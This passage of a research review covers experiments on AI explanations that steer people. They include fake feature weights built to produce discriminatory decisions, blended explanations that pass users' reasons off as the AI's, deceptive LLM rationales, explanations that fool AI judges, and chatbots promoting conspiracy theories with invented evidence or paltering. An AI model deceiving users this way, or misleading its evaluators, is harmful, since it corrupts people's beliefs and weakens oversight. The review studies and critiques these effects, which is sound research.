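Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, replaced such assumptions with a user model trained on people's decisions. Participants saw a case, an AI's yes-or-no recommendation and a feature explanation, and then made the final decision. Li and Yin trained a separate user model for each of the four tasks.

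| Question | AI's accuracy | People whose decisions trained the user model | User model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | 76% | 78 | 74% |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 80 | 79% |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 72 | 65% |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 42 | 76% |

Each person made 15 decisions, so a user model learned from 630 to 1,200 decisions. Some participants saw weights from LIME or SHAP. Others saw weights that the researchers had randomly removed or exaggerated, which let the model learn how people react when an explanation changes. The forecasts were only moderately accurate. Random guessing would be right half the time, and always predicting that people follow the AI might do nearly as well as the trained models.

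To produce an altered explanation, the researchers chose a target decision for a case. A search then adjusted the weights until the user model predicted that decision or the search reached its limit. The only constraint was that the sum of the weights still had to favour the AI's actual recommendation.

This constraint rules out very little. Suppose the AI recommends "above $50,000" for a woman, and the altered explanation is meant to make the user decide "below". It could give her education a small weight towards "above" and her occupation an almost equal weight towards "below". The total still favours "above", but by so little that the user may reject the recommendation.

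The search also started from random numbers and had no access to the AI, so apart from their overall direction, the weights contained no information about how the AI had reached its recommendation. Nothing required the weights to be accurate, so the search could assign any weight to any feature.

### Making decisions less fair

Li and Yin first took the role of someone who wants people to discriminate. In the income task, they aimed to get people to predict that every man earned above $50,000 and every woman earned below it. In the reoffending task, they aimed for predictions that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the text tasks, they wanted people to call Democratic-leaning texts biased and Republican-leaning texts unbiased, and to call texts toxic if they targeted white people but not if they targeted Black people.

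New participants then judged 15 cases each. In each task, between 59 and 92 people saw each kind of explanation (LIME, SHAP or the altered weights). Everyone saw the same AI recommendation for a given case.

The researchers measured fairness by comparing two error rates between groups. In the reoffending task, the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom participants expected to reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom participants expected not to. Decisions are less fair when either rate differs more between Black and white defendants.

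With the altered explanations, the gap in false positives was significantly larger in the income and reoffending tasks, as was the gap in false negatives in the task about biased texts. The gap in false positives was also larger for toxic texts, but the evidence was weaker (p < 0.1). With two measures in each of four tasks, a significant result could occur by chance, but three in the intended direction would be unusual.

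Another weakness is that the analysis adjusted for participants' trust in the AI, which they reported after seeing the explanations. The altered weights may have affected that trust, so adjusting for it could hide or exaggerate part of the weights' effect.

### Making decisions more accurate

Li and Yin then used the same method to help people. The target now came from a statistical method that combined a person's unaided judgement with the AI's recommendation and was generally more accurate than either alone. The altered weights were meant to get people to accept the AI's recommendation when it was probably right and reject it when it was probably wrong.

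Between 46 and 84 people per task saw these versions. In three of the four tasks, their decisions were significantly more accurate than those of people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations. The exception was the task on toxic texts, where people with genuine explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. The researchers recruited the people who saw the altered versions in a separate round, so the comparison is weaker than if they had assigned everyone at random at the same time.

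Even so, people made better decisions with weights that contained almost no information about the AI than with the output of two standard methods. This is hard to reconcile with the view that honest explanations always serve users best.

The alteration may still be harmful, since a false belief can do damage elsewhere, like the false report about the door in the rescue. If the altered weights lead a user to believe that the AI ignores sex when it estimates income, she may later assure her employer that the AI doesn't discriminate.

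An honest alternative would be to give users the system's estimate of when the AI is probably wrong. None of the groups saw such an estimate, so the experiment can't show whether altering the weights had any benefit that a plain warning would not have had.

### Fake weights with ordinary ratings

After the tasks, participants rated the explanations on five-point scales. One question asked how well the explanations revealed how the AI made decisions. Participants rated the altered explanations about as highly as genuine ones for transparency and usefulness, whether the researchers had altered the weights to harm or to help.

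Ratings of trust, satisfaction and ease of understanding were also mostly similar. The one clear exception Li and Yin report is that, for toxic texts, people trusted the AI more with LIME explanations than with the discriminatory versions.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything abnormal. That is plausible, but the ratings don't quite establish it, because the survey had no question about whether the explanations seemed genuine, and each participant saw only one kind. A direct test would show people a genuine explanation and an altered one together and ask which is which.

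Even experts might find that hard, since genuine explanations of the same output disagree. Adding up the weights to see whether they match the recommendation wouldn't help much. Across the four tasks, the correlation between the summed weights and the AI's prediction was 0.88 to 0.97 for SHAP, but only 0.40 to 0.78 for LIME. For the discriminatory versions it was 0.38 to 0.73, so on this check they would look much like ordinary LIME explanations.

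### Hiding reasons that users consider irrelevant

Explanations can also change decisions when nobody has chosen a target decision. Some systems predict which reasons a user would consider relevant and emphasise those. This is not strictly belief-targeted explanation, but a system with a target could use the same technique.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, found that altering feature explanations can reduce overreliance. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a classifier. The screen highlighted the ten words that, according to LIME, had counted most towards the classifier's answer. For some participants, the system greyed out highlighted words that it predicted people would find irrelevant, such as "this" and "to". The greyed words stayed visible, so users could still see that the classifier had relied on them. The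 classifier was error-prone because it had learned from only 200 reviews, and the researchers picked test reviews so that it was wrong about half of them.

In the first experiment, with 118 people, the system learned each person's preferences from comments on ten other reviews. It had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and the mistakes were heavily concentrated in two of them.

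The second experiment, with 161 people, used a majority vote of earlier participants to decide which words were relevant. Some participants now judged randomly drawn reviews, with these results:

| | Ordinary explanation | Irrelevant words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Followed the AI overall | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Judged the review correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |

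Because the AI was wrong half the time, these figures also imply that when it was right, people followed it 93.6% of the time with the ordinary explanation and 95.1% with the greyed-out words. People became better at spotting errors without becoming more suspicious in general. Li and Yin cite this study as evidence that matching explanations to people's own reasoning can increase agreement with an AI, but agreement fell in this study.

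Lai and colleagues suggest that the explanations improved because most people know which words matter in a film review, so the words they dismiss are often the ones that misled the classifier. When the classifier was wrong, 35.9% of the highlighted words in the ordinary explanations supported the correct answer, and greying out irrelevant words raised this to 43.5%. The researchers doubt that the method would work as well if the people choosing the relevant words knew little about the task. The benefit disappeared when other participants in the second experiment judged the original 20 reviews.

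### Presenting the user's reasons as the AI's

Yang and colleagues at the universities of Tokyo and Tsukuba, a different group from the one behind Bayesian Teaching, went further and mixed the user's criteria into the explanation. Their 167 participants first made decisions without help, from which the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. The explanations then showed a blend:

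> weights shown = α × user's weights + (1 − α) × AI's weights

The user sees the AI's own weights when α = 0, and only her own criteria, presented as the AI's, when α = 1.

Suppose an AI's estimate of someone's income depends 60% on occupation, 30% on working hours and 10% on education, while the user would give education 60%, hours 30% and occupation 10%. At α = 0.75, the explanation shows 47.5% for education, 30% for hours and 22.5% for occupation, so education appears to have influenced the estimate most when it actually influenced it least.

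Participants made 50 more decisions, ten at each of five values of α. For each one, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's unaltered prediction with the blended explanation and made a final decision. The researchers didn't tell them about the blending until afterwards.

| Task | Agreement with the AI, compared with α = 0 |
|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Higher at α = 0.75 and above |
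| Would this person want a second date? | Higher at α = 0.75 and above, and also at 0.25 |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | No significant change |

In the reoffending task, people trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it, especially at α = 0.75 and above, but they didn't follow it more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that people stayed cautious because the stakes were high. They also warn that the extra trust could lead people to over-rely on the AI without noticing.

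Yang and colleagues report that matching the explanations to people's criteria also made participants more alike in how easily the AI influenced them. A designer might welcome that consistency, but it could also weaken the protection a group gets from having some stubborn members.

### Why one method reduced overreliance and the other raised agreement

The results differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Lai and colleagues counted how often people followed wrong advice, and half the advice was wrong by design. Yang and colleagues measured overall agreement, which can rise because people follow good advice more often. If Lai and colleagues' film classifier had been right 85% of the time, as it was on the full set of test reviews, the same behaviour would have left overall agreement almost unchanged, at 86.3% before and 85.7% after. So more agreement in one study doesn't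 strictly contradict less overreliance in the other.

The source of the criteria may matter too. The successful version of the film experiment used a majority vote, which tends to cancel out individual quirks. Yang and colleagues used each person's own criteria, so someone who overrates education when guessing incomes would see an AI that seemed to make the same mistake. Lai and colleagues also tried individual criteria and found no benefit. But the majority vote didn't help on those 20 reviews either, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

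The most convincing difference is that greying out a word shows the user that the AI relied on something she considers irrelevant, while blending hides this. If most of the case for "negative" rests on "this" and "to", she has good grounds to doubt the answer. Blending replaces the AI's odd reasons with sensible ones, so the same error looks well founded.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly. An experiment could use both methods on the same task, with the same AI and the same error rate, and count how often people follow wrong advice.

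Lai and colleagues acknowledge that selecting reasons can conflict with being faithful to the AI. They say the aim is to help people process information without deceiving them, and that people should keep control over what they see. Their greyed-out words largely meet that standard, but a blended explanation with a high α doesn't, because the user can't recover the AI's real weights from it.

### What people thought once they knew

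After the last decision, Yang and colleagues told participants about the adjustment and asked what they thought of it. In the high-stakes context, 71.8% disagreed with it, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. People were more accepting in the subjective dating task, but they still expected disclosure.

This is better evidence than the survey about robots' white lies, because these respondents had just received the altered explanations. Their answers show that people's willingness to accept such an adjustment does not justify hiding it from them.

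People also found the adjustment much less acceptable in the reoffending task, where it hadn't changed their decisions, than in the dating task, where even a slight adjustment changed them. A company that waits for complaints before checking for steering could therefore miss the cases where steering is most effective.

*Position*, a 2026 paper, proposes building AI systems that reason like their users instead of altering the explanations. A faithful explanation would then already match the user's criteria. The paper reports that many users consider such a match "essential" when an AI's rationale is important to them. The match would remove the need for invented weights, but it could also remove the clue that helped people in the film experiment, and more users could end up like the radiologists who certified an AI because it agreed with them.

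## Explanations that convince people of wrong answers

People in Li and Yin's experiments rated invented weights about as highly as real ones, so a designer who relied on such ratings would have little reason to prefer the real ones. Ratings are still a tempting target because they are easy to collect and a convincing explanation looks like a good one. A designer who aims for high ratings is trying to make users believe that the explanation makes sense, whatever answer it supports. Language models make this easy, since they can write a fluent case for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

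### Reasons to believe a false headline

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how deceptive explanations affect people's beliefs. They gave news headlines to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and had it complete "This is true because…" and "This is false because…", so that each headline, true or false, got an honest explanation and a deceptive one. Software ranked the explanations by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated themselves, and the researchers then checked their facts and logic. The researchers kept 28 headlines and made no forecast of how the explanations would affect beliefs.

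The 589 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from the AI and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw its explanation. Everyone got both right and wrong feedback, and the researchers told them this only at the end. The table shows the estimated effect of wrong feedback on belief, in points on the five-point scale.

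| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The bare verdict did most of the damage, and the explanation added a little under half as much again.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations moved beliefs further than honest ones. This comparison is weaker because they hadn't registered it in advance and because honest explanations often have less room to move beliefs. Someone who rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. The larger movement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that deceptive explanations are more persuasive.

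Logically invalid deceptive explanations misled people less about false headlines, leaving belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. An explanation counted as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the AI's verdict. For example, if the AI says that a headline about a city banning cars is true, "the council passed the ban on Monday" is a valid explanation, but "the city has terrible air pollution" is not.

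The researchers suggest teaching people to spot logical flaws. This could help against the argument from air pollution, but not against an invented council vote, where the logic is valid but the vote never happened. People who did better on a test of resisting hasty answers weren't significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it more after a deceptive explanation. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so these results may understate how convincing a deceptive explanation can be today.

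### The explanation people found most helpful

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the kinds of explanation that people meet in ordinary use. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether an AI had correctly answered eight problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam and were too hard for most participants to check. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

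The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long text of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. One group saw only the answer, and a second also saw the trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is roughly what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. A fourth saw an explanation written afterwards to argue that the answer was correct, and a fifth saw arguments both for and against it.

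| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

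The most striking result, in the last column, is that participants found the arguments the most helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answers, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them. Traces may not be faithful explanations either, but R1 at least produced them on the way to its answers. The arguments gave participants the feeling of understanding that Nguyen describes, but no information about R1's process.

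False trust is the share of the answers a person accepts that are wrong. Someone who accepts three right answers and two wrong ones has a false trust rate of 40%. The measure ignores rejected answers, so someone who accepts one right answer and wrongly rejects three others scores 0%, the best possible score. False trust can also fall when people accept more wrong answers. Compared with the bare answer, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but false trust fell because acceptance of right answers rose more.

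Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the bare answer, but in their own figures the rate was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They suggest that those participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. The differences in accepting wrong answers are also small. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and the one-sided argument misled people in about four more of these judgements than the bare answer did, which could easily be chance. The two-sided version looks promising for the same reason that X-Selector's full display did better when its forecasts were poor, but it needs a larger trial.

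The gap in helpfulness is too large to dismiss in this way. Anyone who selected the explanation with the highest rating would choose the one-sided argument, even though people accepted the most wrong answers with it and the fewest with the two-sided version.

Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% when they called it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they called it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). They rated each trace after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer. The figures therefore don't show that finding a trace helpful made people careless.

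A convincing explanation can raise confidence even where there is no clear right answer. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 124 people classify news articles as left, centre or right before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Confidence rose whether or not the label matched the publisher's usual leaning. The odds that someone changed their classification were about three times as high after a detailed explanation as after a brief one. For example, if one in ten people switched after a brief explanation, about one in four would switch after a detailed one.

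### More agreement without better decisions

A similar problem appeared in an experiment closer to real work. In 2025, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues described in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* how 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. Two 2026 articles about the study in business publications, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* and iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported that written rationales suppressed "productive overrides", cases where a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation.

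The proposals were real entries in a global health competition run by MIT Solve. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were not. One group screened proposals without AI help, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each one, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Adding rationales made people more likely to follow the AI, but they decided no better than people who saw only its recommendation. People agreed with the AI more often when a rationale was more persuasive or more consistent across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that evaluators used a coherent story as a shortcut. They also warn that rationales may lead people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

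Later reports are more critical of the rationales. According to Okoone, bare recommendations brought decisions closer to those of four expert judges, and adding a rationale removed the improvement. Okoone also reports that people agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, against 54% for people who hadn't seen its recommendations. Rationales therefore seem to have increased agreement little, if at all, overall, though Okoone describes a stronger effect when the AI recommended rejection. The accounts agree that the rationales did not improve on a bare recommendation.

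*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier version of the research, reported that evaluators who engaged more deeply overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale. A rationale may give hurried readers a reason to agree while helping careful readers find objections. But the study didn't randomly assign evaluators to engage more deeply, so those who did may have differed in other ways too.

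### AI judges in place of users

Collecting human reactions is slow, and developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers. Such a judge could serve as the user model in a belief-targeted system, but only if a good explanation for a wrong answer doesn't raise the judge's rating of that answer.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found that a plausible explanation usually misleads a model judging an answer. They tested 14 models that can read both text and images, using questions about medical scans, charts and photographs. Each model saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". In the main test, 96 of the 180 proposed answers were wrong. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the explanation that came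 with it.

| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| An ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The reasoning steps generated with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

With an ordinary justification, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and 9 more of the 84 right ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the effect.

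Cai and colleagues separate two things that could have changed, a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers (d′) and its general willingness to accept answers (c):

> d′ = z(W) − z(R)  
> c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

Here W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R the share of right answers rejected. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. With the averages in the table, an ordinary justification raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61, so the judge becomes little better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84, which means the judge accepts both kinds of answer more readily.

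The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats and information-heavy appeals, but on average worked no better than ordinary justifications. How persuasive the rhetoric sounded did not correlate with how much it misled the judges. Relevance to the answer mattered more: empty text in the form of an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. A designer who supplies a sensible case for each answer can therefore mislead a judge without meaning to persuade it.

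Knowing the answer didn't fully protect the judges either. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly on their own, but after persuasive arguments they rejected wrong answers only 77% of the time, down from 84%.

Two of the 14 models were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly reacted to the explanations, and GPT-5.6 Luna became better at rejecting wrong answers, though explanations misled it on a separate set of images. The open models, most of them small, showed the largest effects, so better judges may reduce the problem. Instructions helped less consistently. Telling judges to be conservative raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1.0.

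Cai and colleagues didn't use the judges to select explanations, but doing so would be risky. If the answer is wrong, the highest-scoring of ten explanations is the one that makes the error look most correct. Selecting by score therefore creates an incentive of the kind Carroll and colleagues describe, and the system would follow it whether or not its reasons were good.

### Predicting the AI's next answer

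A designer could instead aim for explanations that help people predict the AI's answer to an altered question, which is the stricter of Hase and Bansal's two tests. Suppose an AI says that a vegetarian wouldn't eat a Caesar salad, and explains that the dressing contains anchovies. The user then predicts its answer about a Caesar salad without anchovies. If she predicts that the AI will say yes and it does, the explanation has helped. If it still says no, perhaps because of the Parmesan, the explanation has misled her about how the AI decides, even if it sounded sensible.

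Researchers call this measure counterfactual simulatability. The score is the share of correct predictions with the explanation minus the share without it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior*, ran the test with 28 volunteers and GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The measure doesn't penalise overconfidence, so an explanation can get a small positive score while leaving people far too sure of their predictions.

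The participants' comments suggest why some explanations failed. Participants did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up question. In one unsuccessful case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the AI would call police work dangerous. The comparison sounded informative but didn't determine the AI's answer.

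The score also depends on the follow-up questions. Explanations raised accuracy by six percentage points when the follow-up added background facts, but lowered it by two when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up. A developer could therefore make the same explanations look useful or useless by choosing different follow-up questions. Questions like those real users will ask would be fairer, but choosing them requires knowing what users will ask.

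Tests with AI judges alone would have made the explanations look much more helpful. On a larger set of questions, explanations improved the stronger judge's predictions by about 15 percentage points and the weaker judge's by about 31. On the questions that people also answered, the AI's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. An explanation chosen because it improves an AI judge's predictions may therefore do very little to improve a person's.

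Even a perfect score at predicting the AI's answers wouldn't show that people use it well. A user may predict every answer about vegetarian food without knowing which are correct, and then serve anchovies to a vegetarian guest.

### Comparing decisions with the best possible ones

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose judging explanations by how much they improve decisions. The researchers first calculate how much improvement is possible, using an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the truth.

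One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, one that finds nothing scores 0, and not ordering one scores 0.5. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. X-rays sort the 100 into a high-risk group of 50, of whom 35 have the disease, and a low-risk group of 50, of whom 5 do.

| Who gets a biopsy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
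| No one | 0.50 |
| Only the high-risk group | 0.60 |

The best policy without the X-ray is to leave everyone alone, which scores 0.50, while the best possible score with the X-ray is 0.60. An explanation of the AI's advice can't raise that maximum, because the system computes the explanation from the same X-ray and its own prediction. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation computed this way. Such an explanation can help only people who aren't already making the best use of the information they have.

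Suppose doctors score 0.52 without an explanation and 0.55 with one, so the explanation is worth 0.03 out of a possible 0.08. If a more convincing explanation persuades them to order a biopsy for every patient and their score falls to 0.40, that explanation is worth −0.12, even if every doctor rates it as excellent. Guo and colleagues also estimate how much useful information is missing from people's own decisions, so researchers can check whether there is room to improve before they test any explanation.

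They applied the method to two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that LIME considered important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Almost none of those explanations contained useful information that people hadn't already used in their own judgements, so the researchers could have predicted this result.

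In another condition of the fake-review study, the system highlighted words at random, and accuracy still rose by 7 percentage points. Random highlights contain no information about why a review is fake, though they may have changed how closely people read or how much they trusted the AI. Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that people understood anything. Li and Yin's altered weights also improved decisions, so a system designed only to produce good decisions could use them. Designers would need to add a separate requirement that explanations be true.

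The measure also depends on who sets the scores. A patient who dreads surgery might give going without a biopsy a score of 0.8. Having one scores only 0.7 on average in the high-risk group, so even there it wouldn't be worth it for her. An explanation that persuades high-risk patients to have a biopsy would still count as a success on the hospital's scale, even though it would lead her to the wrong decision by her own.

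## A chatbot told to persuade with true statements only

The easiest way to require true explanations from a language model is to add a sentence to its instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a sentence in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They ran four experiments in which chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 American adults. In one experiment, they told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments.

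The researchers gave the language model a target belief, told it what the participant already thought and let it find the arguments. These chatbots weren't belief-targeted systems in the strict sense, though, because no separate user model scored each possible reply.

### A chatbot with the facts on its side

The method comes from an earlier study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model instructed to argue them out of the belief. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

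Participants rated their belief from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In both, it fell by about a fifth, and in the first the effect hadn't faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations as true and one as misleading. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. *Just the facts* (2025), by the original three researchers, compared eight versions of the conversation and found that the effect survived most of the changes.

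In 2026 *Science*, which had published the original study, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The main finding still looks sound. The researchers' corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

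The study left open whether a chatbot could promote a falsehood equally well. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret drug experiments. The chatbot didn't significantly lower their belief, but the group was too small to settle the question.

### People who could move either way

The 2026 experiments used undecided people, because someone who is already sure of a theory can hardly become surer. The researchers recruited them through Cint, an online marketplace for survey participants. Each person named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and gave reasons for and against it. A language model checked that the answer showed real uncertainty, and people who failed could try once more. Another model restated the theory in one sentence, which participants rated on the same scale from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25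 and 75 went on. The average starting belief in the first experiment was 55.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The conversation opened with the participant's own description, so the chatbot could respond to it directly. People could send up to ten messages and usually sent four or five. Participants wrote about 120 words per conversation, while the chatbot wrote from about 820 in the first experiment to 2,580 in the last. Afterwards, participants rated the theory again.

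Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had read that its information might be inaccurate. Those whose chatbot had promoted the theory learned afterwards that it might have used false or invented information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which was given the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions and prompted to rebut each false claim. Afterwards, they rated the theory a third time.

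To measure accuracy, the researchers used software to split the chatbots' messages into claims and keep those specific enough to check, about 12 per conversation. A language model with web access scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false. The same procedure classified 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot arguing for a participant's theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

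### With permission to lie

In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The first used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained so that it would hardly ever refuse a request. The second used the standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The third used the standard version again, but with instructions that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" and should aim to be both accurate and persuasive.

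| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Average accuracy of its claims (for / against) | False claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 65.0 / 77.2 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o (814) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 67.5 / 87.0 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be accurate (818) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85.6 / 89.9 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

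OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, just as often as the version without safeguards. The rise in belief did not differ significantly from the fall in either experiment. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the corrective conversation.

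In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against a theory, a difference the averages do not show. Of these people, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Lies persuaded many people that the theory might be true, while accurate arguments more often led people to give it up.

The corrections worked well. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But they came immediately, and from a system that had full information about the first chatbot's instructions. People misled outside a laboratory will rarely have these advantages.

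### Why the instruction worked

Telling the model to be accurate reduced its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its success in debunking them nearly unchanged. This compares experiments that recruited participants separately, and those in the third averaged about eleven years younger than those in the first two. But arguments against a theory persuaded them just as much, so a general difference in how easily they changed their minds can't explain the result.

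Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the chatbot made no real attempt to promote the theory. Costello and colleagues read 60 of them and found that the model had often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory it was meant to defend. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations.

The rest of the reduction came from weaker persuasion. When the model did try to promote the theory, it achieved 64% of the effect that the standard model had when it was free to lie. If 14.8% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall average was a rise of 4.6, then the other conversations raised belief by about 7.8 points, about 4 less than the standard model's 11.9. The failed attempts account for the remaining 3 points or so. By this rough calculation, the weaker arguments mattered at least as much as the failed attempts,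 although Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the latter.

The model may have refused to promote mainly the silliest theories, which would be the easiest to debunk. The researchers therefore also compared only conversations about theories that it was willing to promote. In those conversations, the case for a theory moved people 3.1 points less than the case against it, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 6.12, which almost reaches zero. Arguing for the truth was still more persuasive when the chatbot tried its best for both sides, but the advantage may have been small.

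### Misleading people with accurate claims

Even with this instruction, the chatbot raised people's belief in false theories by 4.6 points on average, although the claims in favour of the theories were now nearly as accurate as the claims against them.

Some of that rise may be due to the false claims that remained. When the standard model promoted a theory, it made roughly three false claims out of about 12 checkable ones per conversation, and the instruction cut this to fewer than one. But false claims can't explain the whole rise. Costello and colleagues also analysed the quarter of conversations in which the claims supporting a theory were most accurate. In the third experiment, belief rose by 5.1 points in these conversations, slightly more than the average for all participants.

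The model could no longer make up evidence, but it could still mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context or put true statements side by side so that they implied something false. For example, a chatbot promoting the theory about aircraft could truthfully describe MK Ultra without mentioning that secret drug experiments are no evidence about what comes out of an aeroplane. Paltering also works outside conspiracy theories. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), paltering by an AI shopping assistant led people to make worse purchases. After developers trained the assistant on human feedback, its paltering did nearly twice as much harm and became more damaging than its unverified claims.

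In the second experiment, where the model was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. If accurate claims could do that, telling the model to be accurate should have made it only slightly less persuasive. The instruction may have had other effects, perhaps making the model hedge or mention the other side. Or the few false claims in those conversations may have been what convinced people. Either way, the accuracy of the claims is a poor guide to how much a conversation will mislead someone.

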